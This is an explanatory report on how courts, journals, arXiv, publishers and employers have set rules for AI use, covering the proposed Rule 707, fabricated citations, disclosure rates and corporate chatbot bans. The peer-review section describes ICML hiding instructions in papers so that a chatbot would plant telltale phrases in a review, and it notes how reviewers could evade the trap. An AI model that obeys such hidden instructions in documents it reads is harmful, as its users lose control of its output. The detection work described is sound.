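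The bigger weakness of waiting is that successful deepfakes may never be discovered. Courts learned about invented citations quickly because opposing lawyers could look them up, and each discovery became a public example. A deepfake that fools a court produces no such example. The absence of cases could mean that deepfakes are rare in federal courts or that convincing ones are going undetected, and more waiting will not necessarily show which. Publishing the draft would not have answered that question either, but it would have started the slowest part of the process while the committee looked for an answer.

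The committee instead planned a symposium for October 2026, with a panel of AI experts and a panel of trial lawyers. It was to consider whether the deepfake rule was necessary, along with Rule 707, a separate proposal about AI output that a party openly offers as evidence, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. That month, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026) reported the company's warning about deepfake evidence. The warning strengthens Shapiro's question about how a challenger could ever prove fabrication, but also the case for making judges examine where a recording came from. It also fits awkwardly with OpenAI's argument for early release, because more time won't help courts adapt by using a detector if nobody can build one.

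Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules. The work has run into worries about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI.

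## AI output offered as evidence

In some disputes about AI evidence, everyone knows that a machine produced it, and the question is whether the machine was right. For example, a police officer may testify that face-recognition software matched the defendant to a security-camera picture. American federal courts apply a demanding test to such evidence if an expert presents it, but a much weaker one if the witness only ran the software.

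### The test for expert witnesses

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows an expert to give an opinion only if the party offering it shows that four things are probably true: the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury, the opinion rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the expert applied them reliably to the case.

In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for screening out unreliable science. The Court suggested they consider whether anyone has tested a method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, what standards control its use and whether the field accepts it. Judges often decide this at a hearing without the jury. An expert who passes usually also faces cross-examination in front of the jury.

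Judges have already used tests like this against careless use of AI. In Matter of Weber, a 2024 New York dispute over a trust, an expert used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check his damages calculation. He could not remember what he had typed, say which sources Copilot had used or explain how it worked. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the court tried Copilot itself and got a different figure each time it entered the same prompt. The court found no evidence that Copilot was reliable and did not trust the expert's figures.

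In State v. Puloka, also in 2024, a murder defendant in Washington State wanted to show the jury a phone video that his expert had enhanced with AI software. The judge excluded the enhanced version because the software had added detail that the phone never recorded, and specialists in forensic video did not generally accept the method. The standard used in New York and Washington is older than Daubert and depends mainly on whether specialists accept a method. Under both standards, an expert has to justify the use of the software.

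### When the witness is not an expert

Rule 702 does not clearly apply if nobody testifies as an expert. The main obstacle to admitting AI output is then authentication, which has the same low standard for AI output as for a disputed voicemail. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can meet that standard with evidence that the process "produces an accurate result".

In United States v. Gafford (2025), a woman whose mail kept disappearing put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope addressed to herself and traced it to Gafford's home. Gafford objected that she could not explain how an AirTag works, but a federal appeals court held that her account, which included a successful test run, was enough to admit the evidence. That seems sensible for an AirTag, but the same reasoning could admit a face recognition match based on testimony from an officer who has seen the software make one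 correct match.

Another federal court was stricter in the same year, in United States v. Gogic. Prosecutors offered spreadsheets of decrypted messages with a certificate saying that the files came from European police, and the defendant argued that AI had probably helped to produce them. The court refused to admit the spreadsheets without further proof of accuracy. But it treated this as a question of authentication, and Capra thinks it is risky to rely on such a mild standard to test reliability.

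Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, notes that no evidence rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. His article, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), proposes treating AI statements as hearsay. Witnesses generally cannot repeat another person's statement to prove that it is true, but the rule has many exceptions for statements that courts consider trustworthy, and Bellin would treat AI output the same way. The committee doubts that the existing hearsay rule covers AI, because the rule's remedy is to cross-examine the speaker in court, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

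### Two versions of Rule 707

The committee's own solution was a new Rule 707. The version published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. Judges could admit such evidence only if it met the requirements of Rule 702. The rule exempted "simple scientific instruments" without defining them.

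The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026, and Furman set out the new text in his report that month. The redraft includes the four conditions of Rule 702 in its own text, adapted to a machine. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate, only in "exceptional circumstances". A party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice, so that it has a fair chance to respond.

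The redraft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence". It uses a definition Congress wrote in 2020, which covers machine-based systems that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives set by people. The committee also dropped the exemption for simple instruments. The rule would instead exempt facts that courts can accept without proof, such as distances from Google Maps.

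The new wording narrows the rule but leaves its scope unclear. In November 2025 the committee had tentatively refused to limit the rule to "machine learning", partly because it wanted to cover other sophisticated computer systems, as Furman reported at the time. Capra had described Gafford as exactly the kind of case that can happen without a stricter rule, but it is doubtful whether an AirTag counts as AI under the new definition.

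### A face match under the redraft

Suppose prosecutors in a robbery trial want an officer to testify that software matched a shop's camera picture to the defendant's driving-licence photo. Today they might need little more than the officer's account of running the search. Under the redrafted rule, they would first have to tell the defence they planned to use the match, and then normally produce an expert at a hearing before the judge.

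The expert would have to deal with the size of the search. Say the software wrongly matches two different people only once in a million comparisons. If it compares the robber's picture with five million photographs, it will return about five wrong matches on average:

expected wrong matches = 5,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 5

Even if the robber's photograph is in the database and the software finds it, the defendant is one of about six candidates. An officer could truthfully tell the jury that the software makes one error per million comparisons, and jurors might conclude from this that the defendant is almost certainly guilty. With a blurred picture, the error rate might be ten times as high, producing about 50 wrong matches.

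According to the committee's explanatory note, the judge should also consider whether the training data represent the population involved in the case and whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions, which for this robbery would mean tests on grainy camera pictures rather than passport photographs. The judge should also consider whether the system's records allow someone to reproduce the result, and whether independent researchers and the defence can get access to the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, the judge should usually exclude the match, unless an expert can describe the training and show that the error rate is low.

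A match that passed this hearing could still reach the jury without the expert, because the redraft requires proof of reliability only to the judge. Jurors would then hear no cross-examination about the software unless the defence called its own expert, which a poor defendant may struggle to afford. The committee considered requiring an expert at trial too, but members preferred the more flexible version. The note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

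### Arrests and sentences

A false face match can harm someone long before a trial. In Gatlin v. Welle, a man sued the St. Louis police after officers arrested and jailed him largely because of a false match. According to the committee's summary, the officers had no training in the software and had searched a database consisting largely of people of colour who had received traffic tickets. The software can match only people whose pictures are in the database, so a skewed database exposes some groups to more false matches than others. In 2025 a federal judge allowed his claim about the lack of training to proceed. Rule 707 would not have kept him out of jail, because the federal evidence rules do not apply to arrest warrants and the redraft covers only evidence at trial.

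The federal rules generally do not apply to sentencing either, and AI has already influenced a sentencing hearing in a state court. In May 2025 an Arizona judge, Todd Lang, sentenced Gabriel Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter. Horcasitas had shot Christopher Pelkey at a red light in 2021. Pelkey's sister had written a script for an AI-generated video in which her dead brother appeared to address the court. The script presented him as forgiving, though the family had asked for the maximum sentence. Lang said he "loved that AI", according to CBS News.

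Arizona lets victims make such statements in any digital format, The Copper Courier reported. Horcasitas's lawyer filed a notice of appeal within hours. The state and the victims argued that the video was clearly the sister's work and no different from other videos shown at sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). An Arizona court later overturned the sentence, International Business Times UK reported.

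The difficulty in this case was that the judge watched a video in which the dead victim appeared to speak words that someone else had written, before deciding the killer's prison sentence. Neither a deepfake rule nor a reliability rule fits the case well, because nobody claimed that the video was a genuine recording or that the software had worked anything out.

### Arguments over the rule

The American Bar Association opposes Rule 707 as redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Department of Justice likewise says judges can already require an expert when they need one. Gogic supports that view, since the judge demanded more proof without a new rule. Gafford weakens it, because another court applying the same authentication rule accepted a witness who could not explain the device. Whether a defendant can challenge evidence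 from a machine may depend on which judge hears the case.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, supported the aim of the rule but argued that the published text would encourage unreliable evidence. A party that would otherwise have to call an expert might offer the machine's output instead and avoid cross-examination. Requiring an expert at the hearing partly addresses this objection, but jurors could still see the output when there is no witness to cross-examine.

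Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The new definition has not satisfied the Department of Justice, which worries about the many tools courts already accept that combine AI with other technology. Wider coverage also costs money, and the National Law Review expects that hearings under Rule 707 could become as routine as Daubert hearings, with arguments about training data, validation and error rates.

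Critics also called the rule premature. One witness testified at a public hearing in January 2026 that a search of the case law had found no example of a party offering a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). Shapiro, of the Department of Justice, said the problem had yet to appear in court.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association replied that AI output was already being offered as evidence, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that defenders were seeing such evidence. She distinguished between software that copies the contents of a phone, which may need no expert, and an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and infers relationships. Under current law, a non-expert witness could present the AI tool's analysis without meeting Rule 702.

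The two sides were partly counting different things. The witness had searched for conclusions by generative AI, which excludes face matches and many phone-analysis tools. Published cases are also a poor guide, because a defence lawyer with no clear rule to invoke may not object, leaving the judge nothing to rule on. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, and the Department of Justice would have to meet the new standard in its own prosecutions. The American College of Trial Lawyers, an association of experienced litigators, endorsed the rule because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony.

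Of the 59 written comments, three supported the published rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. A narrow majority therefore supported some version of the rule, but few supported adopting it unchanged.

### The timetable

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The committee begins considering AI evidence |
| November 2024 | It agrees to draft rules on deepfakes and machine-generated evidence |
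| May–June 2025 | The committee, then its parent Standing Committee, approves Rule 707 for public comment |
| August 2025 | The judiciary publishes the rule |
| 16 February 2026 | The comment period closes |
| 7 May 2026 | The committee revises the rule but does not republish it |
| 3–4 June 2026 | The Standing Committee meets with no recommendation to act on Rule 707 |
| 15 October 2026 | Date set for the committee to hear AI experts and trial lawyers |

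The revisions were large enough to require another round of public comment. The committee unanimously chose to hear from the experts first, so it could consider Rule 707 alongside its draft deepfake rule, 901(c). A week later, an analyst wrote in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) that any effective date was more than three years away, which would be at least six years after the committee began its work. Law360 had reported in November that officials might shelve the project before then.

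Some of this time went into improving the rule. Commenters persuaded the committee to require notice, and their objections led it to normally require an expert. James Dever, the judge who chairs the Standing Committee, called deliberation "a feature and not a bug" of the process. Other delays were unrelated to the rule's content. A government shutdown slowed the committee's work and led it to hold its November 2025 meeting mostly online, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues*.

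Police forces used face recognition for years before ChatGPT's release, but the committee did not take up AI evidence until 11 months after it. The release may therefore have helped judges notice an old problem, which would support the weak form of OpenAI's claim. It has not yet led to a federal rule. Courts have no national interim guidance, and the federal court for eastern Virginia has said it will not issue AI-specific standing orders, according to Baker Botts' *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* (2026). In Canada, Ontario's rules committee expected to have the text of its draft rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes in November, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

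If Rule 707 does take effect, stronger AI should not make it obsolete quickly, because a party would have to prove that whatever system it used was reliable. The definition of AI and the assumption that a human expert can explain the system are more likely to become outdated. Some commenters expected that AI might one day validate itself, and the exception for other proof could allow that. A judge would then have to decide whether one system's assessment of another counts as evidence.

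## Rules for AI use in journals, conferences and book publishing

Scholarly journals wrote rules about AI much faster than the courts did. The leading journal Science banned AI-written text on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. In the week before, thousands of journals had announced that a chatbot could not be an author, according to *ChatGPT can’t be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say* in Becker's Hospital Review. But most journals came to rely on authors to report their own use of AI, and very few authors have done so.

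### From a ban to a declaration

Thorp (2023), editor-in-chief of the Science journals, explained their ban on chatbot text in *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author*. Science already required original work, and he thought such text did not qualify. He held that the scientific record had to come from people, with machines as their tools. Nature's editors took a milder position that month, refusing to credit a language model as an author, because an author has to answer for the work, but letting researchers use one if they said so in the paper.

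Most publishers followed Nature. Of the policies compared in Purdy's *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*, only Science's forbade AI-generated text. Science dropped its ban in November 2023, after ten months. According to *AI in Publishing*, slides by Science editors Vinson and Kmec, authors could then use AI writing tools if they declared the version and the prompt. They still needed an editor's permission for AI-generated images, and peer reviewers could not use language models.

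Rules that require disclosure of AI use leave almost every step to the author. An author who has had a chatbot rewrite a paragraph has to know the rule, judge whether the help was large enough to disclose, and add a sentence to the methods or acknowledgements. If a paper has no such sentence, an editor cannot tell whether its author used AI.

Journals can enforce funding disclosure more easily than AI disclosure because somebody other than the author has a record of the payment. In the United States, for example, anyone can look up drug companies' payments to doctors in a public database. Only the author and the AI company know what the author typed into a chatbot. Detectors do not solve this problem, since they often flag text that a model only polished, which most journals allow.

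### How many authors disclose

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, measured how well these rules worked. They collected the AI policies of 5,114 highly cited journals in January 2025 and found that about 70% had one. Of those, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI and two allowed it without disclosure. He and Bu then estimated how much AI writing appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers the journals had published since January 2021.

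He and Bu estimated the share of AI-written abstracts by counting adjectives, some of which language models use far more often than people do. Suppose that people use "intricate" in one abstract per 1,000 and a model uses it in 21. If the word appears in 5 of every 1,000 abstracts in a given month, the best estimate is that a model wrote 20% of them, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5. They chose the share that best explained the frequencies of all the adjectives together. The estimate applies to a large group of abstracts and cannot identify any one paper as AI-written.

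The estimated share of AI writing rose from 2023 onwards, at least as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without one. He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that the authors had used AI to help with the writing, and found them in 76 papers, or about 0.1%. The disclosure rate rose to 0.43% in early 2025, but by then about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI writing for every one that disclosed it.

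Two-thirds of the 76 disclosures appeared in journals with a policy, and about the same proportion of journals had one. Having a policy therefore does not seem to have made disclosure much more likely, unless journals with policies publish far fewer papers than the rest.

He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, and papers take months to reach print, so some rules may have been too new to affect the papers they studied. Their search would have missed statements that authors made only in a cover letter or submission form. They also could not separate grammar correction from text that a model wrote from scratch, so some authors may have had nothing to declare. But even with ten times as many disclosures, only 1% of papers would have had one.

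He and Bu suggest that some authors don't disclose AI use because they don't know the rules, and others because they fear that editors and reviewers will think less of their work. Authors who don't disclose it run little risk, so the requirement mainly burdens those who are honest about using AI.

### References to papers that do not exist

Editors can expose a fabricated reference as judges do, by looking for the work it cites. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and confirmed 100 fabricated citations. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), these appeared in 53 papers, each of which had passed three to five expert reviewers. GPTZero sells the checking tool, so it had a reason to find many fabrications, but its staff verified every flagged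 citation by hand.

In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) estimated a higher figure, with about one in twenty NeurIPS papers in 2025 containing at least two hallucinated references. Part of the difference may be that they counted real papers credited to substantially wrong authors as hallucinated.

Fabricated references have become more common in every field where researchers have compared years. A study in The Lancet, summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found nearly 300 papers with fabricated references at six language processing conferences, half of them at a single conference in 2025. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives yearly rates for the same series of conferences.

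| Papers | Earlier share with a fabricated reference | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | 1 in 2,828 (2023) | 1 in 277 (early 2026) |
| Language-processing conferences | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |

Researchers in language processing study language models, so they almost certainly knew that chatbots invent references. Their record weakens the idea that contact with a flawed system teaches people to guard against its flaws.

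The increase is also surprising because the models improved. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early test in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Later tools that search the web before citing fabricate fewer, but still some. If the error rate fell by two-thirds while the share of affected biomedical papers rose tenfold, authors must have been using roughly thirty times as many unchecked AI references. This estimate is crude, but it shows how growing use can outweigh improvements in the models.

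Conferences could catch many of these references before publication. Russinovich and colleagues ran their checker on one conference's papers for about four cents each. At that price, checking all 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 would have cost about $212, though the human checking that has to follow would cost more. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an automated check could not verify 939 of 5,514 references in surveys of AI research. Almost four in five of those failures came from errors in reading the text of the reference, and only 5% of the 939 resembled nothing in the databases. Editors who relied on the software alone would therefore mostly punish authors who had not invented references.

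### Reviews that a chatbot wrote

Peer reviewers use AI too. Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences. For the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), an analysis cited by the website AI Productivity put the share of AI-generated reviews at 21%. The first figure is a share of text and the second a share of reviews, so comparing them does not give a growth rate. ICLR had told reviewers and authors to disclose AI use and threatened to reject papers for extensive undisclosed use.

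The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies for reviewers in 2026. One banned language models, and the other allowed limited uses, such as help in understanding a paper. According to ICML's *LLM Policy*, the conference assigned these partly at random so that it could compare the outcomes. To detect chatbot use, the organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent out for review, according to Library Learning Space (2026). A person reading the paper would not notice them, but a chatbot given the file would be told to include certain telltale phrases in its review.

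This evidence is far stronger than a detector's score. Suppose an honest reviewer would write a given phrase by chance once in 10,000 reviews. Among 50,000 honest reviews, checking for that phrase would wrongly implicate about five people, and checking for two unrelated phrases together would almost certainly implicate nobody. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 500 reviews.

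In March 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, without reviewing them. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the papers belonged to 398 reviewers who had broken an AI rule they had explicitly accepted. ICML could impose this penalty because it generally requires one author of every paper to review other submissions, but the penalty also affected co-authors who had done nothing wrong.

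The trap caught only reviewers who gave a chatbot the whole file and left the phrases in, so the true number of violations was probably higher. Now that ICML has explained the method, a reviewer can copy out the visible text or ask the chatbot to look for hidden instructions. A more capable model might point them out without being asked. Public release did help in one way, because the organisers could test the trap in advance on the same chatbots their reviewers used.

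### arXiv's four restrictions

arXiv is a website where researchers post papers before peer review, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Volunteer moderators check that each one meets basic scholarly standards. In September 2016 it received 9,869 papers. That number took eight years to double and then only two years to double again, reaching 40,363 in September 2026, according to Gault (2026). arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the research is good enough, but it has changed its rules four times in a year to cope with the volume.

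The first change came on 31 October 2025, when arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review (Singh, 2025). Moderators attributed the change to a surge in AI-written reviews but published no figures. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) later found that AI text was more common in review papers than in other papers. However, there were almost six times as many AI-generated papers of other kinds as AI-generated reviews, and the rule did not cover them. The rule could also halve the number of papers in one subfield, Computers and Society.

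In January 2026 arXiv began requiring first-time submitters to find an established author in their field to endorse them, because an academic email address no longer kept out fraudulent papers, according to Library Learning Space (2026). The requirement also keeps out honest newcomers who don't know anyone in the field.

In May, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked a model's output. 404 Media's examples include hallucinated references and remarks that a chatbot left in the text, such as an offer to make further changes. ArXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that some authors who return after a ban have to show that each paper has passed peer review, usually for their next three submissions. All co-authors normally share responsibility, which is risky for anyone listed without permission.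 Sigurðsson said that submitters had even added entire research collaborations without telling them.

Research integrity experts welcomed arXiv's ban but doubted that it could enforce it on a large scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Software flags suspect papers and readers can report others, but staff still have to establish that the evidence is incontrovertible.

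The fourth change, in force since 1 October 2026, is a quota that limits each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what is reasonable for authors who use advanced AI. Moderators used to rein in the few people who submitted far more than anyone could plausibly write, but AI has removed that natural limit on output. A few prolific authors were taking up so much of the moderators' time that other people's papers waited days or weeks.

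The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that the quota limits the amount of published science to what moderators can review in their spare time. Someone whose AI tools run analyses overnight may produce more than two good papers in a month, and rejected papers also count toward the quota. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid the quota by having different co-authors submit their papers, since it applies only to the person who uploads the paper.

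In October, the quota's first month, arXiv received a record 42,152 papers, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the rule. The total may also be the wrong measure, because a quota can stop a few people from monopolising moderators' time without reducing the number of papers.

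### Magazines and books

Fiction publishers faced the same surge in machine-written submissions even earlier. Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine that accepts stories from anyone, closed to submissions on 20 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release. By then, about 500 of the roughly 1,200 stories it had received that month were machine-written. Its editor, Neil Clarke, blamed people who had seen online advice about making easy money with chatbots. The magazine reopened in March.

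That September, Amazon limited authors on its self-publishing service to three new titles a day. An account could still publish more than 1,000 books a year, so the limit could stop only the most extreme automated publishing. Amazon also began asking authors to tell it about AI-generated text, but did not pass the information on to readers.

Traditional publishers can turn down books, but they too may fail to recognise AI writing. In March 2026 Hachette, one of the largest, cancelled the American edition of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* a few weeks before publication and withdrew the British one, which had sold 1,800 print copies, according to The Nightly's *Buzzy Horror novel Shy Girl cancelled for AI use*. The New York Times, quoted in The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*, reported that it appeared to be the first novel a major publisher had withdrawn over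 evidence of AI use.

Readers had complained about the prose of *Shy Girl* for months, but Hachette acted only after The New York Times approached it with evidence, Publishers Weekly (2026) reported. Hachette's investigation concluded that AI had generated large portions of the book, according to The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves*. Ballard denied using AI and blamed an acquaintance who had edited the text.

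Hachette also had a legal reason to pull the book. American copyright law protects only work with a human author, so the publisher might have been unable to stop others from copying it. University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) suggests that this was a large part of the decision. It also mentions a British response, a logo for "human authored" books from the Society of Authors, a writers' union. The logo has authors declare human authorship instead of AI use, which gives honest authors a reason to make the declaration but gives readers no better way to check it.

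Two months after *Shy Girl*, readers found invented quotations in Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a non-fiction book about AI. One of the people misquoted was the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, according to Northeastern University (2026). Barrett can confirm that she was misquoted, while no outsider can settle who wrote the sentences in *Shy Girl*.

### Which rules survive better models

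Rules requiring authors to disclose AI use become harder to enforce as models improve and leave fewer stock phrases for editors to notice. As with lawyers' briefs, disclosure is also less informative once nearly everyone uses AI. It may still be useful for research methods, where a scientist trying to repeat the work needs to know which model classified the data.

A penalty for provable errors stays useful longer because, like Florida's rule on legal citations, it applies however the author produced the text. But editors and moderators treat fabricated references as a sign that the authors never read their own paper. A better model removes that sign without making the authors more careful, so a paper with 40 genuine references and an analysis that nobody checked would pass. Sigurðsson said the tools that arXiv uses to find such papers have a "short useful lifetime", because the models change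 and authors learn to evade the tools.

A submission quota works however well a model writes, because nobody has to judge who wrote the text. But arXiv's limit of two papers a month per person, which seemed generous when people did all the work, will look stricter as AI speeds up honest research, so arXiv will have to keep revising it. A limit on each person also does little to reduce total submissions once many more people can produce papers. If 20,000 people each submitted two a month, arXiv would still receive 40,000.

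## Employers' rules on staff and applicant use of AI

Unlike journals, which have to rely on what authors tell them, employers can block websites on their workers' computers and dismiss anyone who breaks their rules. Large companies used these powers within months of ChatGPT's release. Many that began by banning chatbots now supply them, and some expect staff to use them. Throughout, workers have used AI in ways their employers did not allow or know about.

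### From bans to expectations

In April 2023, Samsung Electronics found three cases in which engineers in its chip division had uploaded sensitive information to ChatGPT, according to *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023). One employee reportedly pasted in confidential source code to get help with a faulty database, and another shared an entire meeting to generate minutes, according to *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023). OpenAI could use such submissions to train its models, so Samsung could no longer control what happened to the information.

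On 1 May Samsung told staff to stop using generative AI and warned that it could fire them for breaking its security rules. KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* describes the rule for the Device Experience division, which makes consumer products. Employees could not use chatbots on any computer, tablet or phone at work, and could not enter company information into chatbots elsewhere. Samsung called the restriction temporary and promised its own tools for translating and summarising documents.

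The restriction lasted three years, during which Samsung encouraged staff to use its in-house AI platform, Gauss. Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday* describes a pilot with about 2,500 employees, after which the consumer division allowed the three services from 12 June 2026. The chip division, where the leaks had happened, still had no date for allowing them, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026). On 21 June, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced that every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea would get the business version of ChatGPT and Codex, a coding tool that now also automates office tasks.

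JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, went through a similar sequence. It banned ChatGPT in February 2023, according to *A major bank has banned ChatGPT* (Estrada, 2023), and Bank of America reportedly did the same (Fortune, 2023). In July 2024 JPMorgan gave many employees in asset and wealth management its own version of ChatGPT, called LLM Suite, and told them to think of it as a research analyst (Fortune, 2024). The bank soon extended it to 60,000 people, according to OODA Loop. OODA Loop also cites a Cisco report that 27% of organisations had banned public generative AI tools at least temporarily.

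By March 2026 JPMorgan was asking about 65,000 engineers and technologists to use AI in their regular work. Its systems labelled them light or heavy users, and the label could influence their performance reviews, according to AI News' *JPMorgan begins tracking how employees use AI at work* (2026). Counting usage gives staff a reason to use AI whether or not it helps. Four months later, PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026) reported that the bank said it was advising workers to think twice about their AI use.

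In a memo of 20 March 2025, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that "reflexive" AI use was now "a baseline expectation". Performance reviews would include questions about AI use, and teams that wanted more people would first have to show why AI could not do the work. Lütke made the memo public himself because he believed someone was leaking it, according to BetaKit's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke tells employees to prove AI can't do the job*. Shopify now publishes the full text for job candidates as *Reflexive AI usage* (2025). Lütke listed the tools available to staff but did not mention confidential data or checking the tools' output.

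Nearly a quarter of financial firms in one survey tied raises, bonuses or promotions to employees' skill with AI, according to KSL's *Wall Street firms tie bonuses, promotions to AI skills, survey finds*.

### Secrets, accuracy and accountability

Samsung's ban protected secrets, but an approved tool can also protect them if the contract stops the developer from training on what employees type. OpenAI promised this to business subscribers in late April 2023, days before Samsung's ban. Samsung still waited three years to approve a tool. It had some reason for caution, because even with that promise the data would go to another company's servers.

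Banning public chatbots or replacing them with secure ones does little for accuracy, because a secure chatbot can invent a reference as easily as a public one. Employers have mostly dealt with this by holding a person responsible for the result. When JPMorgan let staff draft performance reviews with its internal AI in 2025, it told them they remained responsible for the final text and should not use the tool to decide pay or promotion, according to FStech's *JPMorgan Chase allows staff to use in-house AI to draft performance reviews*. Managers at many companies were already writing reviews with chatbots, with or without permission, as Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan and Others Let AI Into Performance Reviews, Cautiously* (2025) noted.

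Accountability failed at Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte's Australian firm for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automates welfare penalties. The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, alerted the media to its errors, according to Newsday (2025). The errors included references to nonexistent academic papers and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

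Deloitte admitted using generative AI to help produce the report, according to a news story quoted by Willison (2025). The department published a corrected version in October, and Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract, CFO Dive reported. The department said some footnotes and references had been wrong but the substance of the review stood.

In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". So the firm had a safeguard that its staff did not apply, as in Judge Wingate's chambers that summer. Rudge could expose the false references because the department had put the report on its website, whereas a client that keeps a consultant's report private has to find such errors itself.

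### How many workers use AI, and how many hide it

The polling company Gallup regularly surveys American employees online, choosing them at random from a panel that it also recruits at random. Gallup says its February 2026 survey covered 23,717 people. The table combines figures from Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years*, Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, and Gallup's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence*.

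| US employees | 2023 | Mid-2025 | Second quarter 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work a few times a year or more | 21% | 40% | 52% | 53% |
| Use it a few times a week or more | 11% | 19% | 30% | 32% |
| Use it daily | – | 8% | 15% | 16% |
| Say their employer has communicated a clear plan for AI | – | 22% | – | 26% |

Between mid-2025 and August 2026, the share of employees using AI daily doubled, while the share who knew of a clear plan for introducing it rose by four percentage points. Such plans are separate from rules about using AI. In 2025, only 30% of employees said their organisation had either general guidelines or a formal policy on AI.

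*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of Melbourne survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including over 32,000 employees, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. The accounting firm KPMG helped to pay for the study, but the university team ran it independently. When asked whether their organisation had "a policy or provided guidance" on generative AI at work, 34% of employees said it had a policy guiding its use, 6% said it had banned generative AI, 41% said it had done neither, and about one in five did not know.

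The researchers also asked how often employees had avoided revealing that they used AI at work or had presented AI-generated content as their own. About 57% admitted to doing so, but this includes people who had done it only rarely, so it does not mean that most workers routinely deceive their employers. Although the survey was anonymous, some people probably still denied it out of embarrassment.

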